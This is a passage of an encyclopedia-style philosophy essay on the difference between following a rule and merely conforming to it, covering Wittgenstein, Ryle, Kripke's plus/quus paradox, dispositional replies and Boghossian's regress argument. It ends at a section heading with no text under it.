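# Following a Rule and Merely Conforming to It: When Is an Agent Credited with Following a Rule?

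## What is the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it?

An agent conforms to a rule by doing what the rule requires, and follows the rule by doing so because of the rule. Philosophers of mind and language have found this sense of "because" hard to explain. A toddler who pushes a bishop diagonally across a chessboard may make the same legal move as a grandmaster, but most people would say that only the grandmaster is following the rules of chess. The problem is to say what the grandmaster has that the toddler lacks.

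Modern work on the problem starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge and repeatedly wrote about rules from the 1930s on. Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), at Oxford, approached it through skill, asking what a good cook or reasoner has that a bad one with the same rulebook lacks. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a reading of Wittgenstein that much of the later literature tries to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats meaning something by a word as analogous to following a rule. Someone who means blue by "blue", for example, applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. If there is a problem about what following a rule consists in, the same problem may well arise for what people mean and think.

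To *conform* to a rule, or act in accordance with it, is to do what the rule requires, for any reason or none. To *follow* a rule is to act in a way that the rule itself guides or explains. The dispute is over how the rule does this. A rule doesn't have to be a written regulation. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, gives Wittgenstein's broad usage, on which a rule is anything people can follow that meets two conditions. A person's grasp or use of it can help to produce and explain what she does, and what she does can accord with it or fail to. Orders, requests, intentions and principles for continuing a series of numbers all meet these conditions.

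### Conformity is cheap

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, considers rules of the form "if C, do A", where C is a condition and A an action. Anyone who does A while C holds conforms to the rule on that occasion, whatever C is. So a woman who opens an umbrella in the rain one Tuesday conforms to the rule to open an umbrella if it is raining. She also conforms to the rule to open one if it is Tuesday, the rule to open one if seven is a prime number, and endlessly many others, though presumably she opened it only because of the rain.

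Things with no thoughts conform to rules in this sense. In Yamada's example, a sugar cube always conforms to the rule to dissolve when it lands in a glass of water. A human body conforms to the rule to sweat when hot. But nobody sweats to satisfy a social norm, out of habit, or by trying to do what a rule about sweating requires, so Yamada treats sweating as conforming to a rule without following it.

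Keeping an appointment is different from sweating. Suppose Anna has agreed to meet a friend at the library at four, and she arrives at four. A good explanation of why she is there will mention what she agreed to, and if they had agreed on five, she would have come at five. By contrast, agreeing to sweat only when cold would not change when she sweats.

Yamada gives three examples of following a rule. An employee changes his password every three months because the company has a rule about it, a woman shakes hands with people she meets because that is the social norm, and another woman drops her loose change into a jar whenever she gets near it, out of habit. Some readers will doubt that acting out of habit counts as following a rule, and Yamada concedes that an account broad enough to cover the jar cannot also explain what separates a social norm from a mere habit. He is looking for what all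 three cases have in common. Adapting a question from Wittgenstein, he asks what is left if we take the fact that someone is following the rule to raise her arm every five seconds and subtract the fact that her arm goes up every five seconds.

### Following without conforming

Yamada's example suggests that an agent can follow a rule without conforming to it, so following is not just conforming with something added. John has a rule of brushing his teeth at 11pm. Daylight saving time has just ended and he has forgotten to put his clock back, so he is brushing his teeth at 10pm. The rule helps explain why he is brushing then, even though doing so breaks it, because he is following the rule by a clock that is an hour fast.

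Yet it sounds absurd to say that John follows the rule to brush his teeth at eleven but always brushes them at half past ten. Yamada concludes that the ordinary word "follow" is ambiguous. In one sense, following a rule requires conforming to it. In the other, it is a state of the person that, along with other facts, can explain what he does, including his failures to conform. Yamada keeps "follow" for the first sense and calls the second "observing" a rule. Most of the philosophical puzzles concern observing, whatever word an author uses for it, because observing a rule can help explain what a person does.

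*Following Rules of Nature, not the Pedestrian Muse*, a reply to Yamada, extends John's case to suggest that someone can follow a rule without ever having conformed to it. Suppose that John has only just adopted his rule of brushing his teeth at eleven and that, because his watch is wrong, he has never done so at that hour. He may still be said to observe the rule. Yamada requires some systematic connection between the condition a rule mentions and the action, and could answer that a watch that is always wrong by the same amount provides one. The reply therefore supposes that the watch goes wrong at random. John now brushes at 10.30, 10.45 or midnight, whenever the watch happens to show eleven, and his rule seems to explain his behaviour as well as before.

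This is persuasive about John's *actions*, since he picks up the toothbrush when he does because of his rule. It is less clear that the rule could ever explain his *conformity*. If his watch happened to be right one evening, he would brush his teeth at eleven by luck. Yamada requires that observing a rule be able to explain at least some cases of conformity, so the two sides partly disagree about what the notion should explain. The example also depends heavily on the watch. Without it, John would just be a man who brushes at random hours and professes a rule about eleven o'clock, and there would be little reason to believe him.

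### Rules that form part of the process

In the Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein drew a related distinction between two ways teaching may contribute to what a pupil later does. Teaching may work as a drill, in which someone points at yellow things and says "yellow" until the pupil reliably picks a yellow ball out of a bag. Wittgenstein compares this with wiring a switch to a bulb. The lesson is a cause of the later behaviour, but the pupil could conceivably have behaved the same way without it. Or teaching may supply a rule that the pupil goes on to use, working with an expression of the rule as she acts.

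A process can be *in accordance with* a rule without *involving* it. Suppose a teacher writes down 1 2 3 4 and asks for the squares, and the pupil writes 1 4 9 16 underneath. Her answers accord with the rule of squaring, but they accord equally well with any number of other rules. (The formula n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same four numbers, but for n = 5 it gives 49 where squaring gives 25.) Writing out her working, 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on, would not single out squaring, because those lines also fit many rules. But if she writes down the algebraic rule for squaring and gets her results from it, that rule is involved in what she does, and no other rule is involved in the same way.

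Wittgenstein's test is whether the symbol of the rule forms part of the calculation. It doesn't matter to him whether the calculation is done in the head or on paper, and he suggests imagining all of it on paper. In his chess example, a table shows the shapes of the pieces in one column and diagrams of their legal moves in the other. If a player looks up each piece before moving it, her play involves the rules. Someone who learned from the same table but no longer uses it plays in accordance with the rules. Her earlier lessons are irrelevant for his purposes because a rule "does not act at a distance".

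The same pages separate reasons from causes. A man who has painted a red patch to order may explain why he used that colour by pointing to a sample labelled "red" that he copied. This describes how he came to paint as he did. If he painted without looking at a sample, he can still point to one afterwards and show that the colours match, which justifies what he did but does not describe how he came to do it. Or he may say that since his lessons the colour simply comes to mind when he hears the word. According to Wittgenstein, this gives a cause, and a claim about causes is a hypothesis that needs evidence from repeated experience.

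The test is clear but very strict. Fluent players don't look up the rules, and Wittgenstein himself allows that the rules of chess need not be involved in playing it. The logician Hintikka, in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*, thinks Wittgenstein wanted an actual expression of the rule to guide the action, but could not reconcile this with all the ordinary rule-following in which no such expression is present to the person. Hintikka believes he gave up around the end of May 1940, a date offered pending further investigation. After that, Hintikka says, following a rule came down to acting in accordance with it, within a larger activity that people have learned to take part in. Others deny that Wittgenstein abandoned the distinction between following a rule and conforming to it. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, defends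 a reading on which the late writings keep it, and illustrates the distinction with a parrot that makes the sounds "996, 998, 1000, 1002". The parrot conforms to the rule "add 2" but has no sense that 1004 would have been wrong in place of 1002.

### Rules and laws of nature

It makes no sense to say that a planet moved wrongly. Ryle used the term *performance rules* for rules that allow for mistakes, such as those of logic, etiquette and cookery. *Logic and Professor Ryle* traces his development of the idea to the years between 1945 and 1952. Quoting a paper Ryle wrote in 1946, Tanney (2009) explains in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science* that only performances can accord with such rules or fail to, and that the rules do not stop anyone from breaking them. By contrast, what a law of nature rules out does not happen.

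Tanney's example of breaking a rule comes from her childhood, when she put a cup of milk into a mixture for oatmeal cookies instead of the tablespoon the recipe called for, and the consistency was wrong. Pointing to the recipe shows what the mistake was. Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move around the sun, can't be used to show that a planet has made a mistake. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers look for another body pulling on it or amend the theory. Tanney concludes that it makes no sense to speak of following Kepler's laws, even for a person who knows them by heart. Child discusses a similar remark by Wittgenstein, that a statute book and a work of anthropology might both say how a nation deals with thieves, but a judge does not use the statute book to find out what people generally do.

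Yamada calls anything of the form "if C, do A" a rule, so for him the sugar cube conforms to one. But Ryle would presumably say that dissolving is not a performance, so no performance rule applies to it. They differ mostly in vocabulary, and on both accounts the cube does not follow a rule.

Performance rules, unlike laws of nature, have *normativity*, which means they make some actions correct and others mistaken, whatever anyone in fact does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and is following the rule "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 is correct and continuing with 13, 19, 20 is incorrect. Hardly anyone disputes that meaning is normative in this thin sense. There is a lively dispute over whether correctness brings an *ought* with it, so that a speaker who means something by a word is thereby obliged to use it in certain ways.

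Yamada thinks that the mere fact that someone follows a rule gives him no justification for keeping it. He imagines an SS officer who follows a rule to kill any Jew he sees. If the officer fails to shoot, he has broken his rule, but there need be nothing bad about that in any sense. Following a rule does bring a standard of success, however. When a man who always checks his alarm clock before going to sleep forgets one night, his failure to check is noteworthy in a way that it would not be for someone who never had the habit. Yamada also warns against confusing the rule with a person's state of following it. Facts about what she does and would do may settle that she is following "if C, do A" without settling what the rule requires, just as facts about a person's mind may settle that she believes the number of stars is odd without settling whether it is.

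### What hangs on the difference

Two cars are stopped at a red light. Ben saw the light change and braked, while Clara's engine died as she reached the line. Both conformed to the rule to stop at red, and they would look the same in a photograph, but only Ben followed the rule. The colour of the light helps explain why he stopped, but not why Clara did. The difference also affects how each driver could be corrected. If both had rolled over the line, a reminder about red lights might have helped Ben, but Clara would have needed her car repaired.

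Prediction is less simple, because many things, such as sugar cubes, are predictable without following any rule. Knowing that Ben follows the rule helps us predict what he will do when his surroundings change. He will probably stop at the next red light too, even in a different car on a different road, whereas from Clara's stop we can learn about her engine but not about how she drives.

A driving examiner would give Ben credit for the stop and Clara none. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, explains why a single action can earn such credit. Calling an action clever or witty credits the agent with a standing excellence that shows itself in the action, and one lucky accident is no evidence of that. Ryle also ties such excellence to correction. Trainers can drill a circus seal to do complicated tricks, but a recruit who learns to shoot or read maps learns to judge his own performance,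 including what mistakes are and how to correct them.

Philosophers have given several accounts of what Ben has and Clara lacks. Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact about a person settles which rule he is following. Intellectualists, whom Ryle opposed throughout his life, hold that acting intelligently requires first consulting a rule or a truth. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks it is enough that an inner representation of the rule is among the causes of the behaviour, even if the agent is unaware of it. Another view, which goes back to the later Wittgenstein, appeals to a practice outside the individual, in which people teach, correct and judge one another's performances. Other philosophers appeal to training, to biological purpose or to a primitive sense of what fits. Yamada's proposal, which depends on how a person acquired her dispositions, belongs to this group. Tanney agrees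 with Ryle that people can act intelligently without consulting rules, and she appeals to the norms for assessing a performance to distinguish it from one that only looks the same. It may also be that conformity is often enough by itself, and falls short only when it is accidental.

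## Can past behaviour show which rule someone is following?

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood the order "+2" will look at the numbers he writes. In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out series such as 0, 2, 4, 6 on command. His teachers have checked his work up to 1000 and found it correct. Then they ask him to continue the +2 series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

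They tell the pupil to look at what he has done, but he doesn't see the problem. He thought this was what they wanted, and he says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since he got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, and to keep raising the step by 2 at each further thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

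The teacher may protest that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. She can't have thought of every step. She may say that she meant him to write the next number but one after *every* number, and that all the steps follow from this. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from such an instruction. Wittgenstein doesn't deny that she already knew that 1002 should come after 1000. He takes this to mean something like "if someone had asked me, I would have said 1002", and compares it to her saying that she would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. These are claims about what she would have done, not reports of a thought she had at the time.

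Section 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, states the difficulty in general form. The paradox is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can interpret any course of action as according with the rule or as conflicting with it. There would then be neither accord nor conflict. This is a problem for conforming to a rule as well as for following one. If nothing settles what "+2" requires after 1000, the pupil who writes 1004 is neither right nor wrong.

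### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turns the paradox into an argument about addition. Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but says that Jones should have answered 5 if she wanted to use "+" as she had always used it. He suggests that what she used to mean by "+" was not addition but another function, *quaddition* or "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

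x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quaddition both give 90 for 50 and 40, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Jones had only ever added numbers below 57, so all her past answers fit both functions.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, there should be some fact about Jones that makes it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things the sceptic wants from this fact. It must make it true that Jones meant addition and not quaddition, and it must show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, so that her answer isn't just a leap in the dark. Kripke lets her cite anything that has ever gone on in her mind, as well as her behaviour.

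The sceptic is asking whether any fact made it true that Jones meant addition, not how she could know what she meant. If Anna forgets which library she agreed to meet her friend at, there is still a fact about which one they chose. The sceptic claims that in Jones's case there may be no such fact. He therefore allows her a perfect memory and full access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that picks out addition, he concludes that there wasn't one. He asks about what she meant in the past only because he needs words with present meanings to state his question. His conclusion would also apply to what she means now.

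Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about a speaker determine that their word "+" means addition rather than quaddition. The second is that, without such facts, it isn't true that the speaker means addition rather than quaddition. The two premises together entail that it isn't true. Most replies dispute the first premise by proposing a fact that would determine the meaning.

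Jones might say that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. *Skepticism About Meaning 2*, a set of course notes, reproduces Kripke's answer. Perhaps by "count" Jones used to mean *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it normally unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Jones has counted only finitely many heaps, so her past counting fits quounting too. The sceptic can treat any further instruction in the same way. Having a special feeling whenever she meant addition would not help Jones either. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland reports Kripke's reply that such a feeling would not tell her what to do in a new case.

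The argument applies beyond arithmetic. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which means a chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. Someone who has never been to the Eiffel Tower has applied "table" only to things that are also tabairs.

### What Jones would have said

Nobody had asked Jones for 68 + 57 before, but if someone had, she would have said 125. She was disposed to give the sum before anyone asked for it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest dispositional account, to mean addition by "+" is just to be disposed to answer with the sum.

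Considering what someone was disposed to say rules out quus as Kripke first defines it, because someone who meant quus and made no mistake would have said 5. It also distinguishes Wittgenstein's pupil from his classmates before any of them reaches 1000, if he was already disposed to write 1004. And it fits Wittgenstein's claim that the teacher knew 1002 should come next, in the sense that she would have said so.

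But Jones is not disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every pair she is able to add and gives 5 for all the others. Then nothing she is disposed to do shows that she means addition rather than quaddition.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are in a sense infinite too. A glass on a shelf in Oxford is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to give the sums of enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian answers, in an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, that we can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri with all its physical properties, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous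 numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean that she has the potential to become world champion. Boghossian seems right, because what Jones would say with a different brain depends on how that brain works, and her actual brain doesn't determine that.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We would naturally say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if what he means depends only on what he is disposed to say, then he means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer. The dispositionalist would like to ignore Smith's mistakes, but she can't identify them without first knowing which function he means.

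Kripke's last objection is that what Jones *would* say doesn't settle what she *should* say. If she is tired she may forget to carry and answer 115, but if she means addition she should still answer 125. How much this adds to the problem about mistakes depends on what kind of "should" this is. Many readers have taken Kripke to mean an unconditional obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he told a seminar in 2021 that he meant only a conditional one. Jones should answer 125 *if* she wants to keep to what she meant before. On that reading, a disposition that singled out addition would also settle what she should say, and the objection would add little to the other two.

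The objection is stronger if it concerns guidance. Jones answers 125 in light of what she means by "+", which is why the answer makes sense to her. The fact that she was going to say 125 anyway gives her no reason to say it. Reiland thinks this defeats dispositional accounts of what words mean, because people normally use words intentionally. He doesn't think it defeats dispositional accounts of how the mind represents things, since not all mental representation can be an intentional action. But even a successful account of mental representation would leave open how a rule guides someone. Reiland adds that Yamada, who defends a dispositional account of rule-following, uses a less demanding notion of it that doesn't require intentional, guided activity. This fits Yamada's view that the woman who drops her change into a jar out of habit can count as following a rule.

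### Repairing the dispositional answer

An obvious repair is to count only what people are disposed to say in good conditions. Jared Warren proposed a careful version of this in 2020. He considers how Jones responds in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her thinking, such as drunkenness, exhaustion, a bad hangover or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her answer must also be stable, which Reiland describes as getting the same answer when she checks. To handle very large numbers, Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones, presumably such as those for adding single digits and carrying.

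Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, reply that a clear-headed Jones who reliably gives the sum might still mean some quus-like function and be reliably wrong. They argue that to rule this out, Warren would have to include in his description of normal situations that Jones means addition, which is what he set out to explain. Warren could answer that on his theory the disposition *constitutes* her meaning addition, so it doesn't matter that other hypotheses are logically possible. He also doesn't need to mention addition to say that someone is sober. Miller and Sultanescu consider a reply of this kind and ask what entitles Warren to assume that such a description will pick out addition.

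Reiland also reports a related objection that seems harder to answer, which Guardo calls the privilege problem. Jones has dispositions when she is tired as well as when she is rested, and we need a reason why only the rested ones fix what she means. Saying that she gets things right when she is rested assumes that we know what counts as right. Smith also remains a problem for Warren's account, which seems to imply that he doesn't mean addition if he forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested, and gets 28 every time he checks. This may be true of someone who never learned to carry, but it is less plausible of someone who would accept a teacher's correction and agree that he had been getting his sums wrong.

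Another repair appeals to simplicity. Addition is a simpler hypothesis about Jones than quaddition, and scientists prefer simple hypotheses. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between these hypotheses only if there is a fact about whether Jones meant addition or quaddition. Crispin Wright adds that Jones can normally say what she means by "+" without inferring it from the best explanation of her past answers.

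David Lewis treated simplicity as part of what determines which rule someone is following, not just as evidence of it. He thought that some properties are more natural than others because they match real similarities in the world. Instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, because quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. In Lewis's phrase, it is "worse by a disjunction". Commentators take him to hold that people's words mean whatever the best overall theory of their use and dispositions assigns to them, and that such a theory must assign the most natural candidates that fit. This view doesn't assign the ordinary rule to everyone. If Wittgenstein's pupil is firmly disposed to write 1004, plain "add 2" doesn't fit him well, however natural it is.

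Lewis's proposal deals with enormous numbers better than Blackburn's, because it doesn't require Jones to have any disposition to add them. But Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that applies both to properties, such as being a table, and to mathematical functions. Merino-Rajme objects that Jones has no access to facts about naturalness when she adds, so those facts can't guide her. Reiland agrees, but thinks Lewis mainly wanted to explain what thoughts are about, and that the objection doesn't affect this use of his idea. Others have appealed to training or biological purpose instead.

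### Crediting someone with a rule

Suppose Omar and Lena have both written the +2 series correctly up to 1000 and stopped there. Omar would have continued with 1002 and Lena with 1004. Their exercise books are identical, so if Omar deserves credit for following "add 2" and Lena doesn't, something outside the books must explain the difference. Accepting this doesn't require scepticism, since a finite list of answers always fits endlessly many rules, as the pupil's 1, 4, 9, 16 did.

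Their teacher could tell them apart by asking what comes after 1000. Omar's answer would show that he isn't following Lena's rule, but it wouldn't rule out a rule that departs from "add 2" at 10,000. A test at 10,000 would rule out that one and still leave others, and the same is true of any finite number of tests.

The teacher may still be reasonable to credit Omar after a few pages. A scientist's measurements also fit endlessly many laws, and most people think that she can still have good reason to accept one of them. Kripke's sceptic makes the further claim that there is no fact about which rule Omar follows. To show this, he has to eliminate every other fact about Omar as well as his record. He considers about ten candidates, including the idea that a person's brain works like an adding machine, but one he hasn't considered might succeed. Kripke is pessimistic about this because he finds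 it hard to conceive of any finite state of a person that one couldn't interpret in a quus-like way.

Lena's good marks weren't luck, either. Her rule was different from the teacher's, but it also required her to add 2 up to 1000, so she conformed to the teacher's rule by following her own.

### Does the argument deny that there are facts about rules?

Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". On his reading, Wittgenstein avoids it by appealing to agreement within a community. Most commentators think this solution still gives up facts about meaning. On their reading, saying "Jones means addition by '+'" is useful but does not state a fact.

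Boghossian and others argue that this position is incoherent. The sentence "Let's write a fugue!" doesn't state a fact either. Suppose it is correct for Glenn to say it if and only if he plans to write a fugue. A sceptic could suggest instead that until next year it is correct if he plans to write a fugue, and after that if he plans to write a novel. If the sentence has a definite use, something must settle which condition governs it. The same goes for "Jones means addition", so anyone who says that this sentence has a definite use other than stating facts seems to need the kind of fact about correctness that the theory denies.

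George Wilson reads the argument as denying much less. In his view, Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects only the idea that a speaker or community first singles out some property or function as the standard for a word, and that this standard then makes later uses correct or incorrect. There can still be facts about what people mean, if we think of them differently. In Sider's terms, Wilson's Kripke accepts that there are no facts of the kind the sceptic asks for, but denies it follows that nobody means addition. Miller has argued that the same sceptical challenge defeats Wilson's alternative.

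Another possible reply is that Jones's meaning addition is a fact about her that doesn't consist in any other fact. Kripke calls this reply desperate because it leaves the nature of the state of meaning addition mysterious. Colin McGinn answers that the sceptic has simply assumed that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. His answer may block the sceptic's argument, but it wouldn't help a teacher who wants to know what the difference between Omar and Lena consists in.

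The argument and its solution may not be Wittgenstein's own. Kripke says only that he is presenting the argument as it struck him, and he endorses neither the argument nor the solution. *The Paradox in PU § 201* reports a common complaint that Kripke considered only the first part of § 201. Later in that section, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, as shown by the way the reasoning places one interpretation behind another.

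John McDowell builds his reading on that remark. He thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever Jones has in mind, she must interpret it before it can require anything of her. According to McDowell, someone who has learned to count in twos can understand "+2" without interpreting it, and so know that 1002 comes after 1000. This knowledge seems impossible only to someone who tries to work it out from outside the practice, from marks and noises alone.

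Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects that McDowell's view doesn't fit Wittgenstein's example, because the pupil is still learning. Earlier in the *Philosophical Investigations*, the pupil copies numerals and continues the series of natural numbers before anyone has introduced him to "+1", so he can't be acting on an understanding of that expression. Ginsborg thinks that children come to grasp rules partly by continuing series, and that being able to go on is more basic than applying a rule. This is plausible about how children learn, but it is a weaker objection to McDowell's point about adults like Jones, who learned to add long ago and don't usually have to interpret a plus sign before using it.

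## Must a rule-follower have the rule in mind?

Rosa and Tom both stop at a stop sign. Rosa stops because the rule requires it, while Tom hasn't noticed the sign and stops because he wants to answer his phone. The natural explanation of the difference is that Rosa has accepted the rule and acts on it, while the rule doesn't affect what Tom does. If this is right, a rule-follower must have the rule in mind in some sense, even if she isn't reciting it to herself.

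This would also explain why Rosa isn't following every rule her stop conforms to, such as a rule to stop at stop signs until next Easter, since she has accepted only one of those rules.

### Accepting a rule and acting on it

Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, gives the most careful version of this view, though he ends up doubting that it can be the whole truth. His example is a rule to answer emails as soon as they arrive. Someone who answers an email at once may just happen to do so. He follows the rule only if he answers *because of* it, and the rule must be his own reason for answering. Suppose a malicious scientist who thinks Boghossian should answer his emails promptly programs Boghossian's brain to make him do it like a zombie. The scientist's acceptance of the rule would then help explain the replies, but Boghossian would not be following the rule.

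Boghossian sets out four conditions on following a rule. If Rosa is following the rule "if you come to a stop sign, stop", she has somehow *accepted* it. What she has accepted sets a standard of *correctness*, which she meets if she stops at a stop sign. When she follows the rule by stopping, her acceptance *explains* why she stops. It also *rationalises* her stopping, meaning that stopping makes sense from her point of view, given what she has accepted.

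Rosa can meet the correctness condition without always conforming to the rule. If she misses a sign behind a tree or brakes too late on ice, she has made a mistake by her own standard, but she may still be following the rule. A rule can also rationalise an action without justifying it. For example, a gambler might bet his house on black after a long run of reds because he follows the rule that a run of one colour makes the other more likely. The rule is bad and the bet is foolish, but the rule explains why he makes it.

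Boghossian also warns that being open to criticism under a rule is not the same as following it. In one of his examples, Nora has a hunch that 36 will come up at roulette and bets all her money on it. We can call her belief irrational, although she wasn't following any rule when she formed it. Likewise, traffic law applies to Tom as much as to Rosa, and a police officer could fine him for not stopping, but he isn't following the law when he stops to answer his phone.

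### The intention view

These conditions leave open what it is to accept a rule. In papers collected in *Rails to Infinity* (2001), Crispin Wright suggested that it could simply be to have an intention. Intentions can be general, so they can cover indefinitely many cases that nobody has thought about. If Rosa intends to stop at every stop sign, her intention covers signs that nobody has put up yet. Boghossian calls this the Intention View. It offers a direct answer to Kripke's sceptic. Jones can mean addition by "+" because she intends to use it for addition, including with numbers she has never added.

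Boghossian considers three objections to the Intention View before giving his own. One is that intentions need explaining as much as rules do, and a naturalist will want to explain them in non-mental terms first. Boghossian agrees that nobody has managed this, but he points out that nobody has managed it for consciousness either, and he doesn't think we have to wait for such an explanation before we can talk about intentions.

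Another objection is that people usually know what they intend but often can't say exactly which rules they follow. Most people make moral judgements every day, yet it is still controversial whether they rely on absolute duties, on weighing consequences, or on some confused mixture of the two. If their moral rules were the contents of their intentions, we would expect them to know. A defender of the Intention View could appeal to *tacit* intentions, which people have without ever spelling them out. Boghossian says no one has yet given a satisfactory account of tacit intentions, though he doesn't think the task is hopeless.

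The remaining objection comes from Kripke's own assumptions. If thinking involves symbols in an inner language, and these symbols get their meaning because we follow rules for using them, then following a rule requires an intention, having an intention requires meaningful inner symbols, and having those symbols requires already following rules. Boghossian replies that a *person* doesn't follow rules for her inner symbols. She has no access to them, and for all she knows they don't exist, so rules about them can't be her reasons for anything. The symbols must therefore get their meaning in some other way.

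In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) therefore concludes that the Intention View can answer Kripke, provided we don't insist on explaining mental content in other terms. McGinn gave the sceptic much the same reply. But Boghossian argues that the view still fails as a general account of following a rule because, even if it can identify *which* rule Rosa has accepted, it can't explain how accepting a rule leads her to act on it.

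### Three regresses

Wittgenstein, Ryle and Boghossian each describe a regress that threatens the idea that a rule-follower must have the rule in mind. The three regresses are easy to confuse. To compare them, suppose that Rosa, a nervous driver, keeps a card on her dashboard that reads "Stop at a stop sign".

Wittgenstein's regress starts from the question of what the words on the card require. "Stop" might mean bringing the car to a complete halt, or slowing to walking pace might be enough. Rosa could try to settle this with a second card that explains the first, but someone could understand that card in different ways too, and a third would be no better. Wittgenstein writes in section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". His own example is a signpost. Child stresses that, on Wittgenstein's view, a signpost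 can show people which way to go without an interpretation to back it up. In section 201 Wittgenstein accordingly says that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it.

Ryle's regress would arise even if there were no doubt about what the card means, because Rosa would still have to use it well. She might read it just after passing the sign, apply it to a sign that faces a side road, or study it for so long that she hits the car in front. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly. So if Rosa has to consult a rule before she can stop intelligently, as intellectualists hold, she also has to consult a rule about consulting rules, and so on. Tanney restates the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, pointing out that following a recipe or a map takes practice and often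 needs correction, so explaining intelligent action by such operations only pushes the problem back a step.

An intellectualist may answer that experienced drivers consult the rule unconsciously. Tanney accepts this if it only means that Rosa no longer needs to go over the rule, because her training has left her able to stop when she should and to notice her own mistakes. But if it means that a hidden mental operation applies the rule for her, Tanney thinks the operation's success is as mysterious as Rosa's was. Some recent writers say that the relevant mental state is triggered appropriately, though not intelligently. Tanney asks why we need the state at all if something can happen appropriately without anyone consulting a rule.

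Tanney's question is a good one if the only reason to believe in such states is that intelligent action seems to require them. It is less persuasive if there is independent evidence for them. Fodor thinks there is, and he tries to stop the regress with operations that the brain performs mechanically.

Boghossian's regress is different again. Let us grant that Rosa knows exactly what the rule means and has thrown the card away, because she now has a firm general intention to stop at stop signs. This intention doesn't mention the junction in front of her. To act on it she has to realise, if only fleetingly, that she has come to a stop sign. Her thinking must then go something like this:

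Intention: If I come to a stop sign, stop.

Premise: I have come to a stop sign.

Conclusion: Stop.

Rosa infers the conclusion, and Boghossian thinks that to infer is to follow a rule. The rule here is roughly "From 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'." But on the Intention View, Rosa can follow this rule only by acting on a general intention to reason in accordance with it. She would then have to infer from that intention that she should draw the conclusion about stopping. This second inference would need a further intention, and so on without end, so she would never brake.

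Boghossian's problem resembles one in a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking Achilles for another premise before accepting the conclusion. Boghossian takes Carroll's problem to be about how we can *justify* a rule of inference, whereas his own arises for bad rules as well as good ones. Suppose Rosa reasons that if there is a stop sign then cars will stop, that the car ahead has stopped, and therefore that there is a stop sign. This is a fallacy, but if she follows a rule in committing it, the Intention View can't explain how.

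Boghossian believes that Wittgenstein had this problem in mind too. In section 219 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who says that a rule, once it has a particular meaning, already marks out the path to follow "through the whole of space". Wittgenstein asks how it would help if this were so. It would obviously help if the only difficulty were how the rule gets its meaning. So Boghossian suggests that Wittgenstein was asking how anything general could guide us in a particular case, even if its meaning were perfectly definite. He admits that it is hard to be confident about any reading of such cryptic remarks. His reading fits section 219 better than section 198, which does seem to be about what a sign means.

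### Where to stop the regress

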